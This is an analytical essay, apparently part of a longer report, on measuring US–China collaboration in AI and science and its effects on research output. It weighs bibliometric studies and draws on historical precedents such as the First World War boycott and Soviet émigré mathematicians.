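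In another respect, ASPI's measure is the more pessimistic one. Its denominator includes papers with no foreign co-author, so a surge in purely Chinese papers lowers the intensity even if researchers who collaborate abroad keep the same partners. Such a surge has happened, with China's share of the papers in ASPI's data rising from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%. The null model of Gallo and colleagues avoids this problem by using only papers with co-authors in more than one country. China's domestic growth also cannot explain the fall in the American share of its foreign collaborations, because that calculation excludes purely domestic papers.

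### Which papers and which authors count

Collaboration between the US and China seems to have changed little recently at NeurIPS, the most prominent machine-learning conference. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers in 2025 had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Ren Mengye, the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the countries. Such papers are under 3% of the total, so a researcher could easily fail to notice them.

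WIRED's 2.7% cannot be compared with ASPI's one in four because the two figures have different denominators. WIRED's is all the papers at the conference, most of which have no reason to involve a Chinese or American partner from abroad, while ASPI's is China's international collaborations. WIRED's method was also rough. The reporter used a coding model to write a script that searched the author field for institutions in each country, then checked as many results as he could by hand. Such a script can misplace the staff of multinational companies, since an author who lists only "Microsoft" may work in Redmond or in Beijing.

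NeurIPS is also an unusual sample because acceptance is competitive, and the groups that succeed are more likely than most to have established contacts abroad. The Chinese boycott will make it a less reliable guide to collaboration from 2026 onwards. If a team from Beijing and Stanford sends its paper to another conference to protect the Chinese authors' careers, the count of joint papers at NeurIPS falls even though the collaboration continues.

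Studies that look beyond a single conference have to define what counts as an AI paper, and their definitions vary widely. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, used 5 million AI papers, more than three times as many as Zhang's team. By contrast, Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* describes a report by the company Digital Science that counted only 60,000 published worldwide in 2024. A broad definition includes people who apply existing methods to crops or X-rays, while a narrow one leaves mostly those who develop the methods. These two groups could have decoupled to very different degrees.

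A comparison of five AI subfields suggests that machine learning may be the most divided. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. From 2020 to 2024, 40% of computer-vision papers had authors in more than one country, while the share in machine learning dropped sharply. Links between China and the United States made up about 12.4% of all international links across the five subfields, but about 8% in machine learning.

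They also calculated the share of author pairs that cross a border. A paper by nine authors in Boston and one in Beijing counts as international, but only 9 of its 45 author pairs do. The two measures can move in opposite directions as author lists get longer. In most of the subfields, the share of international papers rose over the period, while the share of international pairs peaked between 2010 and 2014 and then declined. In machine learning, just under 5% of author pairs were international in 2020–2024.

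Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between the United States and China explain that low figure, but their sample may be incomplete. They identified papers through DOIs, the permanent identifiers given to journal articles, which machine-learning conferences often don't issue. The share of machine-learning papers written with industry also fell to 11.4% in the same years, which is odd because companies were investing heavily in the field. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to companies setting up their own research teams, but missing papers or missing affiliations could also have lowered both figures. The 5% is therefore weak evidence of a collapse, and the same gaps may affect the 8%.

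Papers with authors in many countries can also make two countries appear to collaborate more directly than they do. In the network of Gallo and colleagues, a paper with authors in three countries adds one to each of three links, and a paper from ten countries adds one to each of 45. Some AI papers now have 50 or 100 authors, for instance when every team in a competition signs the summary of the results. An American and a Chinese author on such a paper may never have exchanged a message. ASPI gives a link less weight when a paper also has authors from elsewhere, so its figures are a better guide to direct collaboration between two countries.

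A paper with only one author can count as a joint paper if that author lists both an American and a Chinese affiliation. According to Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*, the number of researchers who listed both on their papers fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, across all fields. When US investigators began to look for undisclosed Chinese posts, researchers had reason to give up their second affiliation or stop mentioning it. When they did, joint papers could disappear from the databases even though the same people were doing the same work.

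### The position of other countries

China and the United States had similar numbers of international AI collaborations between 2017 and 2021, but these were spread differently across countries. Gallo and colleagues found that the United States had a z-score above 2 with 46 countries on several continents, while China did with only 17, mostly neighbours or countries with historical ties to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

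They then examined how ties among the 30 countries that publish the most AI research had changed since 2000. They say two countries converge if their z-scores for joint papers and for citations both rise, and diverge if both fall. These terms describe only the direction of change, so India counts as having diverged from the United States even though the two still work together more than chance would predict.

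Britain and Germany, the largest producers after the two leaders, converged with the United States and diverged from China. A larger group converged with China, including Brazil, Russia and Spain. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which are also in this group, diverged from the United States as well. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel converged with both the United States and China. Gallo and colleagues present these six as bridges that could keep knowledge moving between the two sides.

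The bridges are the least certain part of the result, because several countries changed groups when the team checked it with another null model. That model repeatedly picks two links and swaps their partners, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B. Each country therefore keeps its exact number of joint papers in every random network, not just on average.

| Countries | Main null model | Partner-swapping null model |
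|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany | Towards the US, away from China | Same |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Towards China, away from the US | Same |
| France, Israel, Netherlands | Towards both | Towards only one |
| Canada, Italy, Japan | Towards both | Towards neither |
| Australia, Spain | Towards China | Towards neither |

With the swapping method, no country converged with both. The team reasonably prefers its main model, because swaps between pairs with many joint papers rarely go through, which can leave the network not random enough. Still, the status of France and Japan depends on the choice of null model, which matters to a government that wants to rely on either as an intermediary. The positions of Britain, Germany, India and South Korea are the same under both models.

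Evidence from other fields also suggests a shift towards China. Wu and colleagues found that, across all science, other countries on average preferred American partners to Chinese ones before 2010, and that this preference gradually reversed afterwards. In ASPI's ranking of China's partners by intensity, Saudi Arabia rose from 46th in 2005 to 8th in 2024. Pakistan had reached 7th by 2019, but mainly through work on nanomaterials, so its rise doesn't necessarily extend to AI.

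Some of these positions may have changed since 2021. Australia's main research council gave A$90 million to projects with collaborators based in China in 2019, and A$33 million in 2024. British public funding for joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, ASPI reports, yet the intensity of British collaboration with China only levelled off from 2021. Researchers can evidently keep writing papers together for some time after dedicated funding ends, or pay for the work in other ways. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), an announcement of Digital Science's report, states that China was still the largest AI research partner of Britain, the EU and the United States by absolute numbers in data up to 2024. British collaboration with China can fall relative to expectation while China remains Britain's largest partner, for the same reason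 that this can happen in the United States.

### Policy, the pandemic or China's growth

ASPI credits the change to policy, because the 2019 peak followed the launch of the China Initiative in 2018. The timing only partly supports this, because the separation began before the American restrictions, though they may have accelerated it. Publication lags behind research, so many papers from 2019 came from projects that predate the initiative. In AI, the gap between actual and expected collaboration had been widening since the 2000s. Across all fields, the share of China's papers with American co-authors peaked in 2017, according to a Springer Nature analysis described in Scientific American.

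The pandemic plausibly caused some of the later decline, since it stopped the visits during which researchers plan new projects. But the decline began before the pandemic, which should have affected all of China's distant partners. China's collaborations with other countries also tapered off after 2020, but less than those with the United States. The difference could reflect politics, or American projects could have depended more on students and visiting scholars, who could no longer travel.

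The growth of Chinese research would reduce the American share even without politics or the pandemic. China's researchers published about 759,000 papers in all fields in 2023, nearly twice as many as in 2018, so they have far more potential partners at home. In computing, authors based in China now lead 40% of the articles published by the Association for Computing Machinery, double the share in 2020. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that Chinese researchers in science as a whole have turned inwards, as would be expected if growth had made foreign partners unnecessary. Adjusted for size and distance, China's preference for domestic partners peaked in 2003 and has declined since. The American preference has been stronger than the Chinese one since about 2010 and has risen gradually since 2018.

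The rise since 2018 is consistent with American policy being the cause, but that period also includes the pandemic. None of these teams had an unaffected comparison group, so their figures cannot show how much each of the three causes contributed to the decline.

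## Does losing foreign co-authors slow research?

After 2018, American and Chinese researchers who had worked with each other fell behind comparable colleagues. They published almost as many papers as expected, but other scientists cited those papers less. The studies behind this finding use comparison groups, which simple counts of joint papers lack, but they cover medicine or science as a whole, and none isolates AI. The best evidence for AI itself is a comparison of citations, which cannot separate the benefit of collaborating from the talent of the collaborators.

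### The citation premium in AI

AlShebli and colleagues tested whether joint US–China AI papers have a citation premium, meaning they receive more citations than comparable papers. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and counted its citations in the first two years. They then compared papers led from China with and without a US-based co-author, and papers led from the United States with and without a China-based co-author. They matched the papers on year, team size and the last author's institution, because joint papers tend to have larger teams and, when led from China, to come from stronger institutions. Either difference could attract citations regardless of where the co-authors work.

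Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than matched papers throughout the period from 2000 to 2021. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no citation advantage in the first decade but a clear one in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science, including databases and computer security. It remained when AlShebli and colleagues left out citations from the lead author's own country, so it does not just reflect researchers citing their compatriots. Joint papers were also more likely to get into the five leading AI conferences, whose reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper.

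Stronger researchers may collaborate more, so none of this proves that collaboration makes research better. Suppose strong researchers get 20 citations per paper and ordinary researchers get 5, whoever their co-authors are. Each group writes 100 papers. The strong researchers write 40 of theirs with foreign colleagues, and the ordinary researchers write 10. Joint papers then average 17 citations and the others 11, a 55% premium, even though collaboration added no citations. If a government banned the joint work and the same people wrote the same number of papers at home, total citations would not change.

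Joint US-China papers come disproportionately from people whose work would probably attract attention anyway. AlShebli and colleagues found that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China were more experienced, more productive and more cited than others working in China. After the move, about 54% of their papers had US-based co-authors, compared with under 3% for similar scientists who had not moved from the United States. The pattern extends beyond AI. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* found that papers by Chinese researchers who work abroad or have returned home averaged more citations than other American or Chinese papers.

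AlShebli and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by comparing joint papers with other papers that had the same last author, and the premium persisted. This comparison controls for lasting differences between laboratory heads, but not for differences between their projects. A professor may invite a foreign partner to join her most promising project and leave the routine ones to her students. A joint paper may also receive more citations simply because its authors present it in two countries.

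Comparing partner countries gives another reason for caution. American AI papers had their largest premium with Chinese partners, but Chinese papers did better with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than with American ones. AlShebli and colleagues tentatively suggest that the United States might therefore lose more from a separation. But American AI papers received over three times as many citations as Chinese ones in their data, so American partners are unlikely to have the least to offer. The ranking more likely reflects which Chinese groups work with which countries.

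### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

One way to avoid the selection problem is to follow the same researchers through a change in policy and count all their work, joint or not. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) did this for American life scientists, using the NIH investigations that began in August 2018. The affected group was 35,140 senior scientists who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China.

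After 2018, the scientists with Chinese links published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group, and citations to their biomedical papers fell by about 10%. Their total number of papers hardly changed, but citations to all their papers together also fell by about 10%.

Papers that the China-linked scientists published in a given year had collected an average of 384 citations before the investigations and 147 afterwards, compared with 114 and 48 in the comparison group. Both averages fell mainly because recent papers have had less time to attract citations. The later average was 38.4% of the earlier one for the China-linked scientists and 42.0% for the comparison group. Since 38.4 is about 91% of 42.0, the China-linked scientists' citations were roughly 9% lower than if they had fallen at the same rate as the comparison group's. Adjusting for ethnicity and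 earlier output makes this gap slightly larger.

The two groups started from very different levels. This could bias the estimate if papers by highly cited scientists take longer than average to gather citations, because those scientists would then look worse in recent years. But the gap between the groups was stable before 2018, when the same bias should already have appeared. Reweighting the comparison group to resemble the China-linked one also barely changed the estimate.

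The pandemic is a more serious difficulty, since 2020 and 2021 were two of the three years after the investigations began. Jia and colleagues point out that the decline started in 2019. They also show, in more detail in their working paper, *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), that it was deeper in fields with more US–China collaboration and in fields with more NIH money. The collaboration pattern does not rule out the pandemic as the cause, because China's closed borders would also have done most harm where Chinese partners were most common. The NIH pattern is more convincing, because there is no obvious reason the pandemic would have hurt NIH-funded fields more, but it is also weaker. A one-standard-deviation increase in a field's NIH funding deepened the citation loss by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the same increase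 in US–China collaboration.

Few of these scientists were investigated. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 people, less than 1% of the number in the affected group. Scientists at universities with publicised cases did no worse than those elsewhere. Most of the loss must therefore have come from people who changed their behaviour without being investigated, or whose work suffered when their colleagues changed theirs. The 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed described lower NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start new work with Chinese partners. Several said this reluctance had pushed them into different topics, which made them less productive.

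The scientists published fewer papers with Chinese co-authors. Papers with purely American teams made up for part of that decline, but papers with co-authors from other foreign countries did not. Citations fell for all three kinds of paper. If the scientists had given up only their joint papers with Chinese co-authors and otherwise carried on as before, citations should have fallen only for those papers.

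### Money and new topics

In the preprint *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied research funding across science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They selected US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 and had led or co-led at least one grant. They matched 6,926 of them with 13,685 scientists whose foreign partners were all in other countries. The two groups had similar fields, career stages, funding and citations before 2019. From then on, the China-linked scientists received 17.5% less federal research money a year than expected from the comparison group's funding. Their funding from all sources fell by 10.8%, but that estimate is less certain.

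The grant records do not show why the scientists lost funding. Reviewers may have marked down applicants with Chinese connections, or those applicants may have stopped applying to agencies that might question them. The estimate adjusts for how much each scientist published in the same year. If the tensions reduced publishing as well as funding, that adjustment could hide some of the damage.

Many of the China-linked scientists changed subjects. From 2019 they moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group did, often before they had won any new grant. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in each scientist's new papers with those cited in their earlier ones, since a large difference probably means the scientist has changed subjects. Gang Chen, an MIT professor whom the Justice Department charged under the China Initiative before dropping the case,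 moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

Changing topics seems to have protected the federal funding of scientists with Chinese links. Among scientists who changed topics, those with Chinese links received about as much federal money as those without. Among those who kept their old topics, the China-linked scientists fell behind. Changing topics protected senior scientists and those in fields that few researchers had left, but not junior scientists or those of Asian descent. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, it was associated with even larger losses.

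These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall fall in funding because scientists choose whether to change subject, and those with a good chance of a grant in a neighbouring subject are more likely to move there. Li and colleagues found that papers on new topics received fewer citations, which could explain some of the citation loss that Jia and colleagues found. Scientists who leave the subject they know best may publish as often as before but have less to contribute.

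### Chinese researchers with American co-authors

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on US co-authors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European ones, excluding anyone who had worked with both. They classified the researchers by their papers from 2008 to 2012 and followed them from 2013 to 2021. They call the policy change the China Initiative, but their estimate covers all the restrictions that the Trump administration introduced in 2018, including the NIH investigations.

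These restrictions reduced joint work. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities, in which 16% of those who had recently done research involving China had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration there. In the publication data, the Chinese researchers' output with American co-authors in top journals (the most cited 5% in each subject) fell by about 14% relative to the comparison group's output with European co-authors.

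The quality of their total output fell more than the quantity. They published only about 1% fewer papers, a change that could be due to chance. Their yearly citations fell by 6%, or about four citations per researcher, and their papers in top journals fell by about 9%. If anything, the citation loss was growing when the data ended. Citations from other researchers in China fell too, so the decline was not just due to Americans ignoring Chinese work.

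The Chinese researchers were as likely as the comparison group to gain a new co-author in a given year, but the new partners had weaker publication records than the Americans they replaced. The researchers kept working with Americans they had known for more than five years, while links with newer acquaintances declined. A lasting restriction may therefore do more harm over time, as long-standing partners retire and nobody replaces them.

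Losing an American co-author reduced output by more than that person's share of the work. If a paper has four authors and one is American, the American's share is a quarter of a paper. If someone else could fully replace the American, no papers would be lost. The total loss of top-journal papers was about four times the lost American share, roughly what one would see if none of these papers could have gone ahead without its American author.

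The most cited third of researchers lost about 13% of their yearly citations and the middle third about 6%, while the least cited third published as much as before. Losses also depended on the American partner's role. In most laboratory sciences, the last author provides direction and resources, and middle authors help with the work. Researchers who had mainly relied on Americans as last authors lost 23% of their top-journal papers, while those who had relied on Americans as middle authors lost almost none. Laboratory heads were apparently much harder to replace than collaborators who helped with the work.

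Aghion and colleagues' result depends on adjusting for field, seniority and past output, because without those adjustments the two groups did not move in parallel before 2018. A placebo test gives some reassurance, since no similar break in the trend appeared when they pretended that the restrictions had begun in 2010. But a 2024 study by Li and Wang, with a similar design, found a considerably smaller loss.

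### From individual losses to national output

Aghion and colleagues estimated the effect on China as a whole by multiplying the fall in the American share of Chinese research by the ratio of total loss to lost American share. They calculated the shares by author, so a paper with one American among its four authors counts as a quarter of an American paper.

| Chinese output | American share, 2017 | American share, 2021 | Ratio | Implied loss |
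|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 4% |
| Citations | 7% | 4% | 3.4 | 10% |
| Top-journal papers | 12% | 7% | 4 | 20% |

From the last row, they estimate that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 72,000 without the restrictions. The missing 12,000 papers are 20% of the actual total but 16.7% of the total without the restrictions. A loss is usually measured against what the total would have been, so "about a sixth" describes this one better than "a fifth".

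Most of that sixth is extrapolation. The 23,662 researchers the study followed lost about 355 top-journal papers a year, around 1% of China's output of such papers in 2017. Other researchers surely lost something too, but nobody has measured whether losing an American co-author reduced their output by four times that person's share. Some of them had European partners and stronger records, which could have made a good replacement easier to find.

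The calculation also attributes the entire fall in the American share to American restrictions. The European share of Chinese research held steady over the same years, which gives this some support. If the American share had fallen only because purely domestic Chinese work grew faster than foreign collaboration, the European share should have fallen as well. Other causes specific to the United States could still explain part of the fall, such as Chinese researchers' own reluctance to work with Americans as relations worsened.

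Aghion and colleagues still call the aggregate effect modest. The loss across all papers was only 4%, Chinese output in top journals kept rising despite the restrictions, and only a small part of Chinese research depended directly on American partners. "Modest" is a fair description of the effect on the volume of Chinese science, but less so of the effect on its best work. One in six is a large share of a country's best papers to lose, even if its total output keeps growing.

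The same data suggest that China had more to lose than the United States. In 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers had American co-authors, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones. Joint papers tended to have more Chinese than American authors, so China had about 50% more output at risk. CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration*, a brief from a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests the opposite. It covers the ten countries that published the most from 2010 to 2019. When CSET removed papers written with China, the partner countries' output fell disproportionately compared with China's.

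The counting method can produce such a reversal. If each joint paper counts as one for both countries, removing it takes the same number from each, which is a larger proportional loss for the country with the smaller total. If each country gets credit only for its share of the authors, the country with more authors on the paper loses more. Neither exercise tracks what the researchers did next. CSET's exercise assumes that a joint paper would disappear without the collaboration and that nothing would replace it.

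Aghion and colleagues are also inconsistent about American losses. In their discussion, they cite Jia and colleagues and say that the policy reduced output on both sides, but in their conclusion they say that American researchers with Chinese links do not appear to have suffered. Their own analysis follows only Chinese researchers, so Jia and colleagues' evidence of a loss should carry more weight.

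### A study that found no loss

*Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 working paper by Robert Flynn and colleagues, seems to contradict the finding that Chinese researchers were harmed. As Aghion and colleagues summarise it, Chinese researchers who had cited American work and those who had cited British work had similar productivity trends after 2018.

The two results are compatible because they concern different people. Flynn's group is defined by what its members had read and cited, which requires neither an American partner nor a visa. Many of these researchers had probably never written anything with an American. Suppose that one in ten had, and that those lost 9% of their top-journal papers while the rest lost nothing. The average loss would be 0.9%, which could easily be hidden by the ordinary variation between researchers. Chinese researchers began to cite American work less after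 2018, but the productivity comparison suggests that this did not slow them much. On this evidence, the harm came from losing particular partners.

### How far the results apply to AI

The direction of these findings probably applies to AI research in universities too, because an AI professor who loses a good collaborator has to find another, and the best collaborators are as scarce in AI as in chemistry. The size of the loss in AI is much harder to estimate from these findings.

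Chinese AI research does not depend unusually heavily on American partners. According to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023), purely Chinese teams wrote more than 70% of China's AI papers, and fewer than 12% had American co-authors. These figures count whole papers. If Americans made up about a third of the authors on the joint papers, their share of the work would be under 4%, close to the 3.5% that Aghion and colleagues found for all Chinese science in 2017. If the ratio of 3.7 from Aghion and colleagues also held in AI, ending all this joint work would reduce China's AI papers by at most about 15%. This estimate rests on generous assumptions, and the loss from a partial restriction would be much smaller.

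However, Aghion and colleagues found larger losses in fields that Americans dominated, because researchers in those fields had fewer good alternatives. Americans dominated AI for most of the period they studied. Between 2000 and 2021, American-led papers made up 44% of the most cited 1% of AI papers, while Chinese-led papers made up 11%, according to AlShebli and colleagues. China's share has risen since, so a Chinese researcher who loses an American partner today has a better choice of replacements at home than in 2018. The evidence from those years may therefore overstate the current harm to China.

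Some losses are smaller in AI because researchers post their results online as preprints (papers released before peer review), often with code. A team in Hangzhou can study a former partner's new method on the day it appears. But a preprint cannot replace a senior scientist's guidance, which seems to have been the most valuable thing American co-authors provided. Losing that guidance may also do more harm in a fast-moving field, because a team that spends six months on a dead end can find that others have already moved on.

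The same habits make the existing estimates a poor guide to AI. Aghion and colleagues judge quality partly by publication in top journals, but AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. They also had to exclude computer science from the analysis of the American partner's role that produced the finding about senior co-authors, because authors in that field are often listed alphabetically.

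Losing a foreign co-author could slow research more if that person had access to a large computing cluster. Such a partner became harder for researchers in China to replace after the chip controls of October 2022. All the estimates of lost papers and citations end in 2021, before both the controls and the spread of large language models.

The largest gap in these studies is their coverage of industrial laboratories. The American measures worked mainly through federal grants and the universities that receive them. Companies building leading models depend little on either, so losing an outside co-author in another country would rarely stop one of their projects. These studies are therefore weak evidence about whether losing foreign co-authors would delay the most capable AI systems. Restrictions are more likely to affect those companies by changing whom they can hire.

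The evidence closest to AI concerns scientists who stopped publishing. Li and colleagues counted scientists as having left if they published nothing for three years in a row. The China-linked scientists and the comparison group had been level before 2019, but by the end of 2021, 92% of the China-linked scientists were still active, compared with 95% of the comparison group. The departures were concentrated in engineering and computing and in mathematics and physics. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56% of the China-linked group but 64% of its members who stopped publishing. Some of those who left may have joined companies that publish little, so the country may have kept their skills even though open research lost their work.

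NSF's announced ban could provide a better test of the effect on AI research in several years. Economists could compare researchers who depend on NSF grants with similar colleagues who have other funding, provided their universities do not apply the ban to everyone.

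## What did earlier breaks in international science do?

The studies of US–China tensions follow researchers for only about three years after 2018, too short a time to show whether the losses last. Older breaks in international science, though none involved AI, show effects over a longer period. The First World War cut some scientists off from the best foreign research, and they were still publishing less than expected in 1930. When persecution or political collapse drove scientists abroad, the effects on the host country were mixed. German Jewish chemists increased American invention, while Soviet mathematicians largely displaced American ones.

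### The First World War and the boycott

The First World War divided most of the scientific world into the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. The division outlasted the fighting because Allied scientists founded the International Research Council, which kept their former enemies out of associations and conferences until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this split in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* to estimate what scientists lose when they can no longer follow the best foreign work.

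The dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on arriving journals show how much the First World War slowed delivery. A German chemistry journal that took about 26 days to arrive before the war took about 500 days in 1917, and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. Delivery of *Nature*, which came from allied Britain, slowed from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. In 1919 every international conference excluded Germans, and about half still did in 1925.

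Scientists also cited recent research from the enemy side much less. Its share of their references fell by about 85% relative to the share from home. This was probably because they did not know about the newer work. If they had read it and refused to cite it, citations to the enemy's prewar papers should have fallen too, and they did not.

To test whether this reduced their output, Iaria and colleagues needed a measure of dependence that the war could not have changed. They took the papers that each country's scientists had published in each field before 1914 and counted how many of their references were to frontier research from home, from countries on the same side and from the enemy. They defined frontier research as the most cited 1%, 3% or 5% of papers in a field, counting citations up to the present. American biochemists depended heavily on German research, while American biologists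 did not.

| Source of the frontier research they cited | US biochemists | US biologists |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 67% |
| Countries on the same side, mainly Britain | 12% | 27% |
| Enemy countries, mainly Germany | 32% | 6% |

Iaria and colleagues then followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, using their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. They used a form of difference-in-differences that compares scientists by their degree of exposure instead of dividing them into two groups. With the frontier set at the top 1%, the estimate implies that US biochemists published 0.15 fewer papers a year after 1914 than if they had followed the path of US biologists, a fall of about a third from roughly one such paper every two years. The estimated effect of depending on the top 1% was at least twice that of depending on the top 3% or 5%.

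The losses included some of the most important work. Before the war, scientists in fields that relied on foreign frontier research had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of publishing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination. For a field like US biochemistry, the estimated drop in that chance was about as large, so the chance practically disappeared. This estimate is less certain than the one for lost papers, because the sample contains only 234 nominees and Iaria and colleagues had to infer from later citations which paper had earned each nomination.

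They also searched 2.5 million US patents for new scientific terms that these researchers had introduced in their paper titles. One was "magnetron", which an American physicist introduced in 1923 and later appeared in 997 patents. Scientists who had relied on the enemy's frontier research introduced fewer words that inventors later used, although the estimated fall for US biochemists was only 0.05 standard deviations.

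War could have reduced research in other ways, such as by taking students into the army or chemists into weapons work. But Iaria and colleagues still found a loss of papers when they compared scientists only with others in the same field, on the same side and in the same year. They also found it when they left out chemists or adjusted for each country's war deaths, and there was a similar decline within the United States, where no battles were fought.

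It is harder to tell whether losing contact with the enemy did more damage than losing foreign contact in general. Scientists who had relied on frontier research from allied countries suffered about half the loss of those who had relied on enemy research, and in the main estimate the difference could be due to chance. But post between allies had also slowed, so if reduced access to foreign research caused the losses, we would expect these scientists to suffer a smaller one.

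By 1927, German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, but the scientists most exposed to the break had still not caught up by 1930. Late journals alone probably do not explain why they were behind. These scientists had also spent more than a decade with little contact with the leaders of their fields.

Scientists with above-median output before the war lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest, but a smaller share of their earlier output. After 2018, by contrast, the most cited Chinese researchers lost the largest share of their citations. The wartime evidence therefore supports the claim that productive scientists account for most of the lost output, but not that they always lose the largest share of their own work after a break.

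### Chemists from Germany, mathematicians from the Soviet Union

A break in international science can also move researchers from one country to another. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics from German universities, and after annexing Austria in 1938 it did the same there. About 2,400 German Jewish academics had fled by 1944, according to the Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*.

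In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared US patenting in the research fields of émigré chemists with US patenting in the fields of other German chemists. They studied chemists because patents are an unusually good measure of new inventions in chemistry. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields and remained high into the 1950s, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

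Part of that increase might have happened anyway if the chemists who reached America tended to work in fields that were already growing there. Moser and colleagues therefore also predicted the émigrés' fields from the earlier fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed, since the Nazis chose them by ancestry, regardless of their research prospects in the United States. This estimate also showed a substantial increase.

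The increase came mainly from researchers new to these fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive. Some of the newcomers would presumably have invented something in other fields, so the gain to the country was probably smaller than 31%. If they left the comparison fields, the estimate counts their move twice, as a gain in one group and a loss in the other.

Soviet mathematicians had a very different effect. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how Soviet authorities kept them apart from mathematicians abroad for most of the period between 1922 and the collapse. Officials opened letters from abroad and controlled foreign travel and publication. In 1936 a political campaign against the mathematician Nikolai Luzin included the charge that he saved his main results for foreign journals. His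 colleagues then began to publish almost entirely in Soviet journals.

Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 on statistics. Soviet mathematicians still did first-rate work in isolation, and Andrey Kolmogorov's school in Moscow led several areas in which Americans did little. These comparisons cannot show whether Soviet mathematicians would have achieved more with open borders.

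When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. About 30% went to the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of a study by Borjas and Doran. The study compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet specialities with those whose research did not. Hardly anyone had foreseen the collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their subjects to avoid or attract Soviet colleagues.

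The Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper and more likely to move to a weaker institution or stop publishing. Students of the émigrés did better than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style topics lost more than the émigrés' students gained. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the fall in the Americans' output, so there is no evidence that total output in the United States grew much.

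Newcomers can add to a field's output or displace people already there, depending largely on whether the field can expand. Suppose 100 mathematicians each write one paper a year, and ten émigrés arrive who each write 1.5. If universities create ten new posts, the total rises to 115. If the number of posts is fixed and the émigrés replace ten Americans, the total rises only to 105, and the original group's output falls to 90. Mathematicians compete for a limited number of university posts and journal pages, but patent offices don't limit how many chemical inventions they patent.

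Moser and colleagues counted patents by everyone in a field, while Borjas and Doran concentrated on the Americans already working in it. Neither study found that established researchers became more productive on average, so the results conflict less than they first appear to.

Competition can also increase without migration. Mathematicians who stayed in Russia began to publish in the West, and Borjas and Doran conclude that competition for journal space, as well as for jobs, reduced output elsewhere. If decoupling shuts out foreign competitors, some domestic researchers might therefore publish more even though their field as a whole learns less. Contact with Soviet mathematicians also brought knowledge that these output figures don't measure. Ganguli and MacGarvie cite a study showing that émigrés increased citations to Soviet-era work.

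The country that scientists leave can suffer even if their immediate colleagues do not. Borjas and Doran describe two studies by Fabian Waldinger of German universities after the Nazi dismissals. Doctoral students did worse when eminent scientists left, but the colleagues who remained were no less productive. Similarly, Chinese researchers after 2018 were hurt most when the American partner they lost had been the senior one.

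### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, governments deliberately cut scientific ties with it. Ganguli and MacGarvie report that the European Union suspended cooperation with Russian public research bodies in its main funding programmes, stopped paying them and barred new contracts. The US government issued guidance to end federally funded collaborations with research institutions affiliated with the Russian government. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, decided in June 2022 to end its agreements with Russia, but cooperation continued until 30 November 2024.

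In 2023, 25% of Russian publications had a foreign co-author, about the same as India's 24%. We can't tell from one year's figure how much the war in Ukraine affected collaboration. Russia's partners seem to be changing, since a growing share of its international papers have Chinese or Indian co-authors, while the shares with American and German co-authors have fallen.

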